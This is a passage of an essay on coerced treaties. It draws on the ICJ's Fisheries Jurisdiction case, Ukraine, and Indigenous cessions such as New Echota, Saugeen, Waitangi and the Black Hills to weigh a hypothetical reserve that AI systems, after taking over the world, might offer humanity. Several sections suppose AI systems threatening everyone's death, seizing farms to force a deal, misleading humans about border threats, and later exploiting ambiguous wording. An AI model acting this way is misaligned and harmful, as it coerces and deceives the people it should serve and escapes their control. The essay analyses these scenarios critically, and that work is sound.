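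Sinclair's view fits the narrow rule well, since fear of hunger can influence a government as much as fear of bombs. But it loses much of the moral appeal of treaties. People usually think a state should keep its word because it chose to give it, and a signature is a poor reason to hold a state to a treaty if it could equally have come from a government choosing freely or from one whose people were starving.

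Tribunals have been cautious even with claims of armed coercion. In 1961 Iceland agreed that Britain could take disputes over its fishing limits to the ICJ. When Iceland extended the limits in 1972, Britain sued, and Iceland answered that it had made the agreement while the Royal Navy was using force in its waters. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1973), the ICJ accepted the rule that coerced treaties are void, but found no clear evidence that Iceland had been coerced, despite the warships off its coast. Judge Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico dissented, partly because he thought a great power's navy could put enough pressure on a small country just by being there.

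In 1981 a tribunal took a similar approach to a boundary dispute between Dubai and Sharjah. Their rulers had agreed in the 1950s to let British officials draw the line, when Britain controlled their foreign relations and kept the peace in the Gulf. The tribunal held that influence and pressure of this kind didn't amount to coercion in international law. The rulers would have been aware of Britain's power whether they felt forced to agree or freely wanted a British decision, so that power alone didn't show why they agreed.

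### Would voiding a coerced peace prolong the war?

Burlamaqui's worry has come back in the debate about how to end the war in Ukraine. By late 2025, when Rasmussen was writing, the war had killed or wounded more than a million people. Russia was demanding that Ukraine formally give up territory, stay neutral and change some of its internal policies. Members of the Trump administration had at times supported Ukraine giving up land. Rasmussen and Urbanová conclude that a treaty on such terms would be void, because Russia's invasion was unlawful and Ukraine would be signing to stop it. Other countries would have a duty not to recognise Russia's title to the territory. In Urbanová's view, Ukraine would also keep its right to fight for it.

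The possible treaty between the United States and Iran raises the same problem. Najandimanesh, who teaches at a university in Tehran, describes a large American and Israeli attack that began in February 2026, followed by a ceasefire, a naval blockade and American warnings of strikes on refineries and power plants if Iran refused a deal. By early July 2026, the two governments had reportedly agreed only on a preliminary framework for sixty days of talks. Najandimanesh argues that the warnings would be evidence of coercion if a treaty followed, but leaves open whether the treaty would be void. That would depend on why Iran signed and on whether the attacks were lawful, which the United States and Iran would surely dispute.

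An aggressor may be willing to stop fighting in return for a province. If no treaty can give it valid title, its victim has less to offer, and the aggressor may fight on until the victim can never try to take the province back. The people who die in those extra months get no benefit from a rule that makes other wars less likely. Daniel Schwartz has suggested that weak states lose more from the rule than strong and middling ones do, because they most often need to give something up for peace.

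Rasmussen answers that concessions often fail to buy peace. Germany took the rest of the Czech lands after Munich, and Russia invaded Ukraine again seven years after the second Minsk agreement. Making an exception would also teach other governments that conquest can succeed. These examples are fair but selective, since people remember Munich more vividly than the concessions that worked.

If voiding coerced treaties made each war 20% deadlier, because some aggressors would fight on, the rule would still save lives overall as long as it prevented more than one war in six. Nobody knows the real value of either number. Rasmussen studied 55 peace agreements between states since 1945 and found that 24 of them formally transferred territory. Twelve of these left the border to a commission or court, five belonged to the settlement of the Second World War, and four handed power to newly independent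 states. Only three transferred land directly between existing states, and none of those was a clear case of a victim rewarding an aggressor.

This is encouraging for defenders of the rule, but Rasmussen warns that it doesn't prove cause and effect, because wars of conquest were becoming rarer for other reasons too. No international body has ever declared one of these agreements void under Article 52. In 14 further cases, land changed hands in practice without any formal transfer, so part of the rule's effect may have been to change what governments write down.

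Those informal outcomes do reduce the rule's drawbacks. India and Pakistan have lived since 1949 with a ceasefire line through Kashmir that neither accepts as a legal border. Fighting can stop this way without a treaty that rewards anybody. Rasmussen thinks a similar arrangement in Ukraine, with a lasting ceasefire before any final settlement, would be more likely to be lawful than an exchange of land for peace. But it might be less durable, because a state that still has a right to the land has a reason to wait for a chance to retake it.

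In the threat case, voiding the agreement couldn't prolong a war in this way, because humanity couldn't fight long enough for the conflict to count as a war. AI systems that wanted the land could simply take it.

### What carries over to a reserve

The table shows how these rules would apply to a reserve if AI systems and humanity were two states and the ban on force protected both.

| Situation | Result | Reason |
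|---|---|---|
| AI systems threaten to kill everyone unless humanity signs | Void | They procured the treaty by an unlawful threat |
| AI systems could take everything but threaten nothing | Probably valid | Power alone isn't a threat |
| AI systems refuse to sell humanity food that they own | Probably valid | Economic pressure isn't armed force |
| AI systems threaten a negotiator's children | No valid consent | They coerced a representative |
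| Humans attack first without provocation, lose and sign | Valid within limits | The AI systems used force in self-defence |

The agreements in the silent-power case and the sale of food could still be unfair, even if the law would not void them. Diplomats at Vienna declined to void unequal treaties partly because they feared endless disputes and partly because states that gained from economic pressure opposed a wider rule. Neither reason shows that the terms of such treaties are morally acceptable. Lawmakers often choose not to prohibit a wrong, such as lying to a friend, because courts would handle it badly.

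If a treaty made under threat is wholly void, humanity also loses the AI systems' promise to leave the reserve alone. Humanity would keep every right it had before, including its right to the rest of the Earth, but it couldn't use the treaty to claim anything new, such as a supply of medicine the AI systems had never owed. Locke's rule, which binds only the stronger side, is better for humanity here.

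States chose the harsher rule to deter aggressors, and deterrence depends on other states. A conqueror wants foreign governments to recognise its title so that it can trade and sign agreements on behalf of the territory. If a single group of AI systems held everything outside the reserve, it would have no one else's recognition to seek. If several groups dealt with one another, the others might refuse to recognise a share that one had extorted from humans, but only if they cared about extortion or feared being extorted next.

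More basically, Article 52 applies to treaties between states, and it relies on a ban on force that those states had already accepted in the UN Charter. AI systems that had taken over the world would have accepted no such ban, and the ICJ would be in no position to hear humanity's complaint. The law therefore can't establish that it would be wrong for them to threaten people. That has to be argued on moral grounds, as Locke did when war was still legal. The history does provide some evidence that his principle can be accepted outside philosophy, because governments that had profited from coerced treaties for centuries eventually agreed, at least on paper, that unlawful force shouldn't create rights.

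Article 62 of the Vienna Convention would matter more in the early case. It lets a state leave a treaty because circumstances have changed, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the agreement, and the change has transformed what the state must still do. The article doesn't apply to treaties that fix a boundary. If humanity and the AI systems copied this rule into an early agreement, the AI systems couldn't later use their enormous growth in power as a reason to redraw the boundary, because everybody had expected that growth and the boundary would be exempt anyway.

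## What became of the nations that ceded land and kept reserves?

By the late nineteenth century, most Western lawyers no longer counted Indigenous nations as states, so the law of treaties between states gave those nations little help. Yet Britain and the United States had made treaties with them for generations, and kept the land they had gained. Porter (2021) counts more than 600 treaty documents in the United States alone between the Revolutionary War and 1900 in *Treatied space*. Many were land-cession treaties, in which a nation is said to have given up land, often keeping a smaller reserve. These are the closest historical parallel to the agreement that AI systems might offer humanity.

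### New Echota: twenty signatures

The Cherokee accepted the protection of the United States by treaty in 1785. By 1830 they had a written constitution, a newspaper and an elected principal chief, John Ross. Georgia wanted their land, declared that its laws applied there, and in 1832 gave Cherokee farms to white settlers by lottery.

Georgia also jailed Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Chief Justice John Marshall borrowed Vattel's point that a weak state may accept a stronger one's protection and still govern itself. American law on tribal governments still relies on this decision, but it helped the Cherokee little at the time because Georgia ignored it and President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the eastern nations to move west,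 did not make the state comply.

In October 1835 the full Cherokee council turned down $5 million for all the nation's eastern land. The American commissioner, John Schermerhorn, then called another council for December at New Echota, in Georgia. He warned that he would count anyone who stayed away as having given "their assent and sanction to whatever should be transacted", according to the treaty's preamble in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Treaty of New Echota, 1835*. About 500 of the nation's 16,000 members came, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *The Treaty of New Echota and the Trail of Tears* (2016). Twenty men signed, and neither Principal Chief John Ross nor any other officer of the nation was among them.

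The Cherokee signers gave up 7 million acres in exchange for land in what is now Oklahoma and $5 million, about 71 cents for each acre they ceded. They believed that Georgia would take everything whatever they did. One of them, Elias Boudinot, later argued that a minority may do what the majority would do if it understood its danger. That argument might justify carrying an unconscious man out of a burning house, but the Cherokee were able to decide for themselves and had said no two months earlier.

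The Cherokee continued to protest the Treaty of New Echota both before and after its ratification. DocsTeach's *Cherokee Petition Protest New Echota Treaty* describes a petition in which 3,352 Cherokee urged the Senate to reject the treaty, while the National Council objected that the signers had no authority. The Senate ratified it in May 1836 by a margin of one vote. Councils across the Cherokee Nation then declared it void and gave their resolutions to the general commanding American troops there, who sent them to Washington. According to James Mooney's *Myths of the Cherokee* (1900), the President replied that he was surprised an officer would forward such a disrespectful paper, and that he would carry out the treaty without modification.

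By then Jackson had already modified the treaty. The signers had insisted that some families be allowed to stay in the east on their own land, and would probably have refused to sign otherwise. Jackson wouldn't allow it, so supplementary articles, which the government's document site GovInfo reproduces, cancelled those rights. In 1838 the army began to force out everyone who remained. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Handout G*, 14,000 had to march west and 4,000 died. The United States had also promised that no state would ever include the new land without Cherokee consent. Congress later divided most of that land into private plots, and in 1907 the land became part of Oklahoma.

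The treaty is invalid for lack of authority, whether or not there was duress. Schermerhorn's notice also shows how easily a stronger party can manufacture consent if silence counts as agreement. He treated people as consenting if they simply stayed at home, while Hobbes would at least have required them to live openly under the conqueror's protection.

### Saugeen: the protector who said he couldn't protect

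In August 1836, about 1,500 Anishinabek people gathered on Manitoulin Island in Lake Huron to collect their yearly presents from the British Crown. Sir Francis Bond Head, the new lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada (now southern Ontario), went there to learn about their living conditions and made two treaties in one day. According to Shanahan's *The accidental treaties*, he had no formal authorisation for them and told London only afterwards. In one, five men of the Saugeen Anishinabek surrendered about 1.6 million acres.

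Coyle, in *Marginalized by Sui Generis*, uses this agreement to ask why Canadian courts readily test contracts for duress but have hardly ever tested treaties for it. In 1731 an English pawnbroker refused to return household goods pawned for £20 unless the customer paid an illegal surcharge. The customer paid, and the court found that the pawnbroker had unlawfully compelled him. Any law student could say how to decide that dispute, but nobody can say with confidence what the law is on the 1.6 million acres.

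According to a missionary who was there, Bond Head warned the Saugeen that white settlers were coming, that he couldn't protect their land, and that they would lose it if they didn't give it up. In his own record of the day, he mentioned "the encroachments of the whites". The chiefs concluded, by another account, that they were "poor and weak and must submit". In return, Bond Head promised houses, help with farming, and permanent protection for their remaining land, the Bruce Peninsula. He offered no money. One Saugeen chief protested within five weeks, and eleven years after the agreement the Crown added a yearly payment, apparently because of protests.

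Under the law that Coyle describes, a victim of duress must show that the pressure was illegitimate and left no reasonable alternative. The British judge Lord Scarman described the typical victim as someone who gives in deliberately because he sees no other practical choice, a description that seems to fit the Saugeen chiefs closely.

Whether the pressure was illegitimate is harder to say, because Bond Head warned about what other people would do rather than threatening an attack himself. But the Crown had already promised, in a royal proclamation of 1763 and again at a council at Niagara in 1764, to keep settlers off this land. He was therefore like White's police detective, who asks for money to investigate a theft when that is already his job. In exchange for the land, he offered the same protection that he said he couldn't provide. Coyle adds that the Crown was both the nation's protector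 and the only permitted buyer of its land, which could also support a claim of undue influence. Coyle doesn't predict how a court would rule, since it would need evidence about how bad the encroachment was and what legal remedies the Saugeen had.

Some of that evidence came out in a later lawsuit, whose trial lasted 97 days and produced almost 5,000 exhibits. In *Chippewas of Nawash Unceded First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2023), the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the trial judge's findings that the Saugeen had signed reluctantly, mainly for the promise of protection, and that the Crown had then done too little to keep that promise. The Crown could have posted notices, appointed constables and punished trespassers, as it did elsewhere in the province.

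In August 1854, a Crown official named Thomas Anderson asked the Saugeen to give up most of the peninsula too. When they refused, he told them they couldn't stop the settlers, and that he didn't think the government would "take the trouble to help" while they opposed their own interest. In October his superior, Laurence Oliphant, told them that keeping settlers out would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. They then surrendered about nine-tenths of their remaining land. Once he had the treaty, Oliphant took several steps to curb squatting.

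The courts held that Anderson had spoken dishonourably but hadn't made a threat, that Oliphant hadn't lied, and that the treaty came about because the two sides finally agreed on terms. This seems too generous to the Crown. Kiener argues that if someone could easily remove another person's threat and doesn't, they are helping it succeed. The Crown failed to remove this threat for eighteen years, then gained a peninsula because of it. But the Saugeen hadn't asked the courts to cancel the 1854 treaty, so no judge had to decide whether their consent to it was valid.

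AI systems that guarded humanity's reserve could make the same speech. They might say that other AI systems were pressing on the border, that the guards couldn't hold them back for long, and that a smaller reserve would be easier to defend. People would have no way to tell whether this was true.

### Waitangi: two texts

The Māori of New Zealand signed from a much stronger position, before the balance of power had turned against them. In 1840 there were perhaps 80,000 Māori and about 2,000 Europeans, so a chief who disliked the British proposal could safely refuse, and several powerful ones did.

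Britain had told its representative, Captain William Hobson, to obtain sovereignty by free and intelligent consent. The missionary Henry Williams and his son translated the English draft into Māori overnight. In the English text, the chiefs ceded sovereignty to Queen Victoria, but in the Māori text they gave her *kāwanatanga*, a word the missionaries had coined for governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs. More than 500 chiefs signed over the next few months, all but 39 on the Māori version. Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country before the signing was finished.

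In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, found that the northern chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. It defined sovereignty as the authority to make and enforce law over their people and territories. The Tribunal found that the chiefs had agreed to share power with a governor who would control the settlers and keep the peace. It also concluded that Britain intended to acquire sovereignty but that its agents never explained this clearly. The government replied that the Crown has sovereignty all the same. The Tribunal had deliberately not ruled on how the Crown got the authority it has today.

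The chiefs were free to refuse, but they consented to something different from what Britain claimed. Similarly, a man who agrees to lend his neighbour a field hasn't sold it if the document he freely signs turns out to be a deed of sale in a language he can't read.

The disagreement did little harm while Māori were the stronger side. By 1860 the settlers outnumbered them. The government went to war with several tribes and confiscated more than 3 million acres. In the South Island it relied on purchase, and between 1844 and 1864 the Ngāi Tahu people sold 34.5 million acres, nearly all to the Crown, for less than £15,000. They kept reserves of about 37,500 acres, roughly a thousandth of what they had sold. In 1877 New Zealand's chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity" as a cession of sovereignty.

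Humanity could make the same mistake in an early agreement. People and AI systems might both sign a promise that humans will "govern themselves" within the reserve, while the AI systems privately take this to cover schools and parking but not research into new AI. The difference might not come up for fifty years, and by then only the AI systems could enforce their reading.

### The Black Hills: sell or starve

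The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, also negotiated from a position of strength. In 1868, after two years of war, the United States agreed in the Treaty of Fort Laramie to abandon its forts along a road through their hunting grounds and to set apart all of present-day South Dakota west of the Missouri River for the Sioux. The treaty also required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any later cession of the reservation for it to be valid, a safeguard that might have saved the Cherokee.

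In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills, inside the reservation. The Sioux refused to sell, and President Ulysses Grant quietly stopped keeping miners out. The army went to war in 1876 with bands that hadn't reported to the government's agencies, and lost badly at the Little Bighorn in June. In August, Congress voted to give the Sioux no more food until they ceded the hills. Commissioners carried a finished agreement from agency to agency, and about a tenth of the adult men signed. Congress enacted it anyway in February 1877.

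The Sioux needed rations because settlers and hunters had destroyed much of their game, and because the army had taken weapons and horses from people on the reservation. A defender of the United States could say that it no longer owed anybody food, since the four years of rations it promised in 1868 were over, and that food in exchange for land was an offer compared with ending the rations. Even so, this is very close to the case in which AI systems seize the farms and then offer a well-supplied reserve to the hungry.

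The claim reached the Supreme Court in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). The government argued that it had acted like a trustee, exchanging one kind of property for another for the benefit of the Sioux. The Court held, eight to one, that Congress had taken the land. The government therefore owed the hills' 1877 value, $17.1 million, plus 5% interest for each year since, which came to more than $100 million. The Sioux tribes have never accepted the money because they want the hills and don't want to appear to have sold them. The sum has since grown past $1 billion. The missing signatures helped the tribes win compensation, but the Court didn't return any land.

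An earlier decision explains how Congress could ignore the three-quarters rule. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche contained the same rule. In 1892, commissioners collected signatures for an agreement to open most of their reservation to settlers. Many Kiowa said that the interpreters had misled them and that too few men had signed. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled without counting the signatures. It held that Congress may override treaties with Indigenous nations, and that judges must presume it does so in good faith. In 1980 the Court refused to apply that presumption to claims for compensation, but Congress can still override the treaties.

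A rule requiring most of humanity to approve any change to the reserve would be an obvious request. The three-quarters rule was a good version of this, clear and easy to check. It failed both times because the party it was supposed to restrain also made the final decision on whether it applied.

### Did terms harden as power grew?

These four cases are famous partly because they went badly, so they can't show what usually happened. *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), by the political scientist Arthur Spirling, covers nearly all the American agreements, almost 600 of them, signed between 1784 and 1911. Spirling used a computer to measure how similar each pair was by the short strings of characters they shared. This method takes some account of word order, which matters for telling who gives what to whom. The single scale that best captured the differences ran from mild agreements,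 such as those about peace and friendship, to harsh ones in which nations gave up land and resources.

Treaty terms became harsher for Indigenous nations over the nineteenth century. Spirling found that the growing economic and military power of the United States explained this trend better than Congress's 1871 decision to end the president's power to make treaties with them, which made little difference to the terms. This is consistent with bargaining theory, which predicts that a nation gets a smaller share when its alternatives to a deal are worse.

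Because American power rose almost continuously, the study can't easily separate its effect from that of other things that rose with it, such as the number of settlers who wanted land. Spirling also measured the text of the treaties, not what people did later. The Treaty of Fort Laramie, for example, was quite generous to the Sioux on paper.

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (2021), by Justin Farrell and colleagues, uses treaties, maps, government records and tribal sources to estimate how much land each nation in the contiguous United States once had, and compares it with what the nation has now. The total fell by 98.9%, counting shared territory once for every nation that used it. Of the nations in the historical data, 42.1% have no recognised land today. The rest hold, on average, 2.6% of their former area. The government moved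 people an average of 239 km. Their present lands have more days of extreme heat and less rain than their old ones, and are less likely to lie over oil and gas.

These totals combine land that nations lost by treaty with land they lost by war, theft and legislation, so they don't show that signing made things worse. A nation that refused every treaty might have lost more. The reserves themselves later shrank. Indigenous nations in the United States held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress began to break up reservations into private plots, and about 48 million in 1934, when it stopped. Most of that loss came decades after the treaties that were supposed to settle who owned the land.

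### A share kept and a share granted

In 1855 the Yakama ceded most of their territory in what is now Washington State, but kept the right to fish at their usual places. About forty years later, the Winans brothers owned land beside one of those places on the Columbia River. They installed fish wheels under a state licence and shut the Yakama out. They argued that the treaty gave the Yakama only the same rights as any other citizen, and that other citizens couldn't cross private land to fish.

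The Supreme Court ruled for the Yakama in *United States v. Winans* (1905). It reasoned that they had fished at the disputed sites long before the United States existed, so their right to fish there couldn't have come from the United States. In the treaty they had granted some of their rights to the United States, and the fishing clause was "a reservation of those not granted".

Suppose the woman with the garden sells her neighbour the far half and keeps the half nearest her house. That half is hers for the same reason it always was, and so is the apple tree beside the house, even if the contract doesn't mention it. If she instead sells him the whole garden and he agrees to let her use the half nearest the house, she depends on his permission, and the tree is his unless the contract mentions it. Three years after *Winans*, the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a reservation in Montana.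 It held that the people there had a right to water from the river, even though their agreement hadn't mentioned any.

In Bond Head's other treaty on Manitoulin that day, the Ottawa and Chippewa gave up their claims to the islands. The islands became property "under your Great Father's control", belonging to whichever Indians the Crown allowed to live there. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaty Texts* also includes the treaty that followed in 1862. In it, the Crown cited the earlier surrender, decided it would be "expedient" to give each head of a family 100 acres, and arranged to sell the rest of the good farmland to settlers and invest the money for the Indians.

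The Saugeen treaty of 1854 is worded very differently. The chiefs surrendered most of the peninsula except for several reserves, which "we hereby retain to ourselves and our children in perpetuity". A surveyor then drew one boundary wrongly, leaving out part of a beach, and the Crown sold that part. Because the nation had kept the beach, it could argue that the Crown did not own what it sold. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal for Ontario agreed that the whole beach had always belonged to the reserve. Osler (2025), a law firm, calls this the first time a court has let an Aboriginal interest in land override the title of private owners.

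Judges also help protect a kept share by reading a treaty as the weaker side would have understood it. Marshall did this in *Worcester*, where a Cherokee treaty described the Cherokees' hunting grounds as "allotted" to them, which sounds like a gift. He doubted that people who couldn't read English would have distinguished land allotted to them from land marked out as theirs. The rule stops a clever drafter from turning a kept share into a granted one, but it doesn't help with pressure. Coyle complains that Canadian courts have worked hard on what treaties mean while saying little about how the Crown got people to agree to them. Searching for what both sides intended makes little sense if one side could dictate the other's intentions.

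An older right doesn't always help in court, either. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), a group in Alaska that had never made a treaty asked for payment after the government sold timber from the group's land. The Supreme Court held that the United States owed nothing, because Congress had never recognised the land as theirs. The Sioux could win compensation because they had a treaty. This is morally backwards, since people own their home whether or not a stronger neighbour admits it, but it suggests that humanity should want its right to a reserve recognised in writing.

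The wording of a reserve agreement should reflect this difference. If AI systems "grant" humanity the Earth, humanity accepts that the Earth was theirs to give, and anything the agreement leaves out presumably belongs to them too. If humanity keeps the Earth and promises not to interfere elsewhere, it concedes much less for the same planet. A few distant galaxies or a supply of new medicines would still be a grant under any wording, because humanity has no earlier claim to them.

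### Nations that still defend their treaties

Porter objects to histories that treat Indigenous nations as helpless. In many regions they were stronger than the colonists for most of the eighteenth century, and they used treaties to secure trade and alliances. Many understood a treaty as a relationship that both sides had to keep renewing. The Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations research centre, similarly describes consent in *Spectrum of Consent* as an ongoing condition that depends on good relations. On that view, even a freely given signature in 1836 would have lost its force as the Crown neglected the peninsula.

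Nations sometimes refused to cede land and kept it. In 1862 most of the chiefs at the eastern end of Manitoulin Island rejected the Crown's plan. The Crown left their land out of the treaty, and people there still call it unceded. This is some evidence that a stronger party can accept a refusal, though the Crown still had the rest of the island to sell.

Even treaties made under pressure have later proved useful to the nations that signed them. In 1974 a federal judge, George Boldt, ruled that fishing clauses like the Yakama's entitled nations in western Washington to up to half of the fish that could safely be caught, and the US Supreme Court largely upheld his ruling in 1979. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Crown had acted dishonourably under two treaties of 1850. The Crown had promised yearly payments that could rise if the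 land became profitable, but the payment had stayed at $4 a person since 1875 even though the land produced enormous wealth. In New Zealand, tens of thousands of people marched in November 2024 against a bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, and parliament voted it down the following April.

A nation can consistently say that a treaty was coerced and still demand that the other side keep it. A victim of duress may usually keep a contract in force instead of cancelling it, and Locke too held only the stronger side to its word. The Saugeen were therefore consistent when they sued over the broken promise of 1836 without trying to undo either surrender. Cancelling the treaties would also have been very hard, since thousands of other people now live on the land.

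Relying on a treaty also does not show that the original consent was valid. If a kidnapper takes a ransom and then breaks his promise to release a man's daughter, the father can hold him to the promise without approving of the deal. Coyle notes that a court may refuse to cancel a contract if the victim affirmed it after the pressure had ended. That is reasonable for a shipowner who has other ships, but less so for a nation that has lost nine-tenths of its land and has only the treaty left to protect it.

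The more convincing part of the counter-view is that an agreement can be worth having even if it gives the stronger side no right to what it took. Later generations could cite the specific promises in these treaties, while nations with no treaty often had to argue without any such promise, as the Tee-Hit-Ton did.

### How far the comparison goes

The nations that eventually won did so in the other side's courts. The Sioux waited 103 years after losing the Black Hills, and the Saugeen waited about 170 for their beach. They could win because the stronger side was divided. Some missionaries had protested against Bond Head's treaty, almost a third of the US Senate voted against New Echota, and later judges were willing to rule against their own governments. AI systems might have many dissenters or none. If they had none, humanity could document every broken promise and still have no one to appeal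 to.

Settlers also wanted the reserves themselves, because the land was good for farming or had gold under it. AI systems that could build what they needed from other planets would have less reason to want a small part of the Earth. On the other hand, colonial governments needed Indigenous people at various times as soldiers, guides and trading partners, and for much of the period had to fear their armies. The gap in power between AI systems and humanity could be far wider from the start, and the worst outcome would be the death of everyone.

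Encroachment is a more useful part of the comparison than greed. The British government probably wanted to keep its promise to the Saugeen, if only to avoid trouble. It broke the promise mostly through inattention, while settlers cut timber and built cabins. A promise by AI systems would be just as weak if it didn't bind all of them, including copies and successors that had never agreed to it.

The comparison also depends on humanity's prior claim to what it cedes. Indigenous nations were living on the land they ceded, so their history is a close comparison for a treaty that takes nine-tenths of the Earth but a much weaker one for a treaty about empty space. Those nations also had no part in creating the people who displaced them, whereas humans are building AI systems and could still decide which ones to build.

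The Lakota, the Māori and the Saugeen would also have to live with any agreement made on humanity's behalf, and it might require them to give up land they had already fought for more than a century to keep or recover. A government that signed for them without asking would be repeating roughly what Schermerhorn did to the Cherokee.

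## Who could agree on humanity's behalf, and could they understand the terms?

At New Echota, twenty men signed for the Cherokee without authority. The Cherokee council and elected chief had the authority to agree but did not. Anyone who signed for humanity would face a harder problem, because no person or council has ever had the job of making agreements for everyone alive.

### Everyone, most people, governments or whoever is in charge

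Requiring every adult to agree would protect dissenters from losing anything against their will, but the world's roughly 5.5 billion adults would never all agree, and one person's refusal could keep everyone else out of a reserve that might save their lives. Nobody could even ask the few peoples who live in voluntary isolation. Their decision to avoid contact can itself express a refusal, according to *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the Human Rights Council. Unanimity among adults would also leave out more than two billion children and everyone not yet born.

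A majority vote could at least produce an answer, but its supporters need to explain why it binds the minority. Locke thought that a majority may decide for everyone only because each member first agreed to join the community. Rousseau likewise held that majority rule presupposes at least one unanimous agreement. People have never joined a worldwide community that decides by vote where they may live. If nine of the ten families on a street vote to sell all ten houses, the tenth family still owns its house. A vote might reasonably settle things that people can only do together, such as promising not to send ships beyond the solar system, but it is a poor justification for taking a dissenter's farm.

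A majority of voters can also be a minority of humanity. Suppose that 60% of adults vote and two-thirds of those voters say yes. That would be 2.2 billion people, or about 27% of the world's population. Parents can decide many things for their children, so perhaps some of those votes should count for the voters' children too. But nobody has that relationship with people who will live ten thousand years from now.

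Governments already make treaties that citizens who opposed them and later generations have to live under, because a treaty binds the state. But it binds only the states that accept it, so a country that refused the reserve would keep its land. That protects only dissenters whose government agrees with them. Letting most states decide for the others would be worse, because in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, states with roughly 8% of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. Governments also don't own galaxies that they could cede. More than a hundred states have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which says no country may claim sovereignty over outer space.

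In practice, the AI systems might deal with whoever was in charge, perhaps a president or the head of the company that built them. International law can hold a country to agreements made by a ruler who seized power. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell two years later, and the next government refused to honour his dealings with foreign companies. William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, arbitrated the dispute in 1923. He decided that Tinoco's government could bind the country because it had actually been in control, however it had come to power. He still rejected the companies' claims, because the Royal Bank of Canada had known that its money was for the personal use of Tinoco and his brother, and an oil concession had broken the constitution then in force.

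A ruler who signed for humanity could easily be in Tinoco's position if the AI systems promised to look after him personally. Dissenters, children and future people would count only as far as he cared about them. The AI systems could also help a friendly candidate into power and then negotiate with him.

Since children and future people can't agree to a treaty now, some philosophers ask what they would agree to. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) distinguish explicit consent, tacit consent, which people give by obeying, and hypothetical consent, which depends on whether reasonable people would accept the rules under impartial conditions. Only hypothetical consent can cover people who don't exist yet. It is a useful test of whether terms are fair, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if a woman would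 have sold her bicycle for £500 yesterday, nobody may take it today and leave the money.

### Why a permanent ceiling is harder to authorise

Suppose one treaty limits humanity to a tenth of the Earth for thirty years and then lapses unless people renew it, while another sets the same limit forever. Most people who sign the thirty-year treaty will live to judge the result, and today's children will vote on whether to renew it. Those who sign the permanent treaty mostly give up other people's options. With a steady population of 8 billion and lifespans of 80 years, about 100 million people are born each year. Over a million years, the treaty would bind 100 trillion people, or about 45,000 for each of the 2.2 billion who voted yes.

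The law often treats guardians in a similar way. A guardian can usually rent out a child's house to pay for her schooling, but in many places the guardian needs a court's permission to sell it, because the child can't get the house back when she grows up.

Thomas Jefferson thought no generation could bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it but don't own it outright. Using mortality tables, he calculated that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that. Madison replied that people would struggle to plan if laws kept expiring. He added that one generation may leave debts to the next if it also leaves benefits, such as independence won in a war.

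Madison's reply has some force here, because people would find it hard to plan around a border that might move every few decades, and the AI systems might offer much less for a temporary promise. But later Americans could pay off a war debt or repeal a bad law, whereas nobody could undo a permanent ceiling.

Past rulers have also given up land forever. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867, and few people think Russians born since then are entitled to it. But later Russians could still move, trade and grow richer elsewhere, while a limit on everything humanity may ever have would leave future generations with nowhere outside it to go.

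Even a right to cancel the agreement would be worth little unless the AI systems left most of the other nine-tenths of the Earth unchanged, or were able and willing to restore it.

### Free, prior and informed consent as a checklist

Governments and companies that want to mine Indigenous land, or move people off it, already face the question of how a whole people can agree. The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) sets the standard of free, prior and informed consent. Each people holds this right collectively and decides for itself through representatives it has chosen, so one dissenter can't block a project. If the same rule applied to a reserve, the Māori could refuse to give up their land even if the rest of the world had voted yes.

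| Word | What the Expert Mechanism asks for | What this would mean for a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No threats, coercion or manipulation, and a people that chooses its own representatives and helps to design the talks | AI systems couldn't choose whom to negotiate with, or withdraw services from people who refused to talk |
| Prior | Talks that begin while the proposal is still taking shape, with enough time to decide | Talks would start before AI systems had fixed the borders or built anything outside them |
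| Informed | Clear and accurate information about the project's size, reasons, reversibility and likely harm, and funds for independent institutions | People would learn what AI systems planned for the rest of the Earth and whether anyone could undo it |
| Consent | An explicit yes to each part, usually in writing, with agreed times for review and renewal | Silence wouldn't count, and one vote couldn't cover everything forever |

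Consent given under threat is not free, but consent might still be free if the stronger side has made no threat. States are nearly always much stronger than the Indigenous peoples they consult, so if unequal power alone ruled out free consent, those peoples could almost never give it. The Expert Mechanism asks the stronger side to act in good faith and hopes the process itself will reduce the imbalance.

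People disagree about what happens when an Indigenous people refuses consent, and the Declaration's wording varies. Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent to laws that may affect them, which could mean only that states have to try. Article 10 is stricter. It forbids any relocation without consent and requires agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, an option to return.

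The Expert Mechanism thinks arguments about a "veto" undermine the standard, but it requires a state that goes ahead after a refusal to prove that overriding the people's rights is necessary and proportionate. Commercial gain isn't a good enough reason. It also criticises a ruling in which Norway's Supreme Court counted the Sami Parliament's participation in the government's favour, although the parliament hadn't consented. Counting participation this way gives people who refuse consent a reason not to take part.

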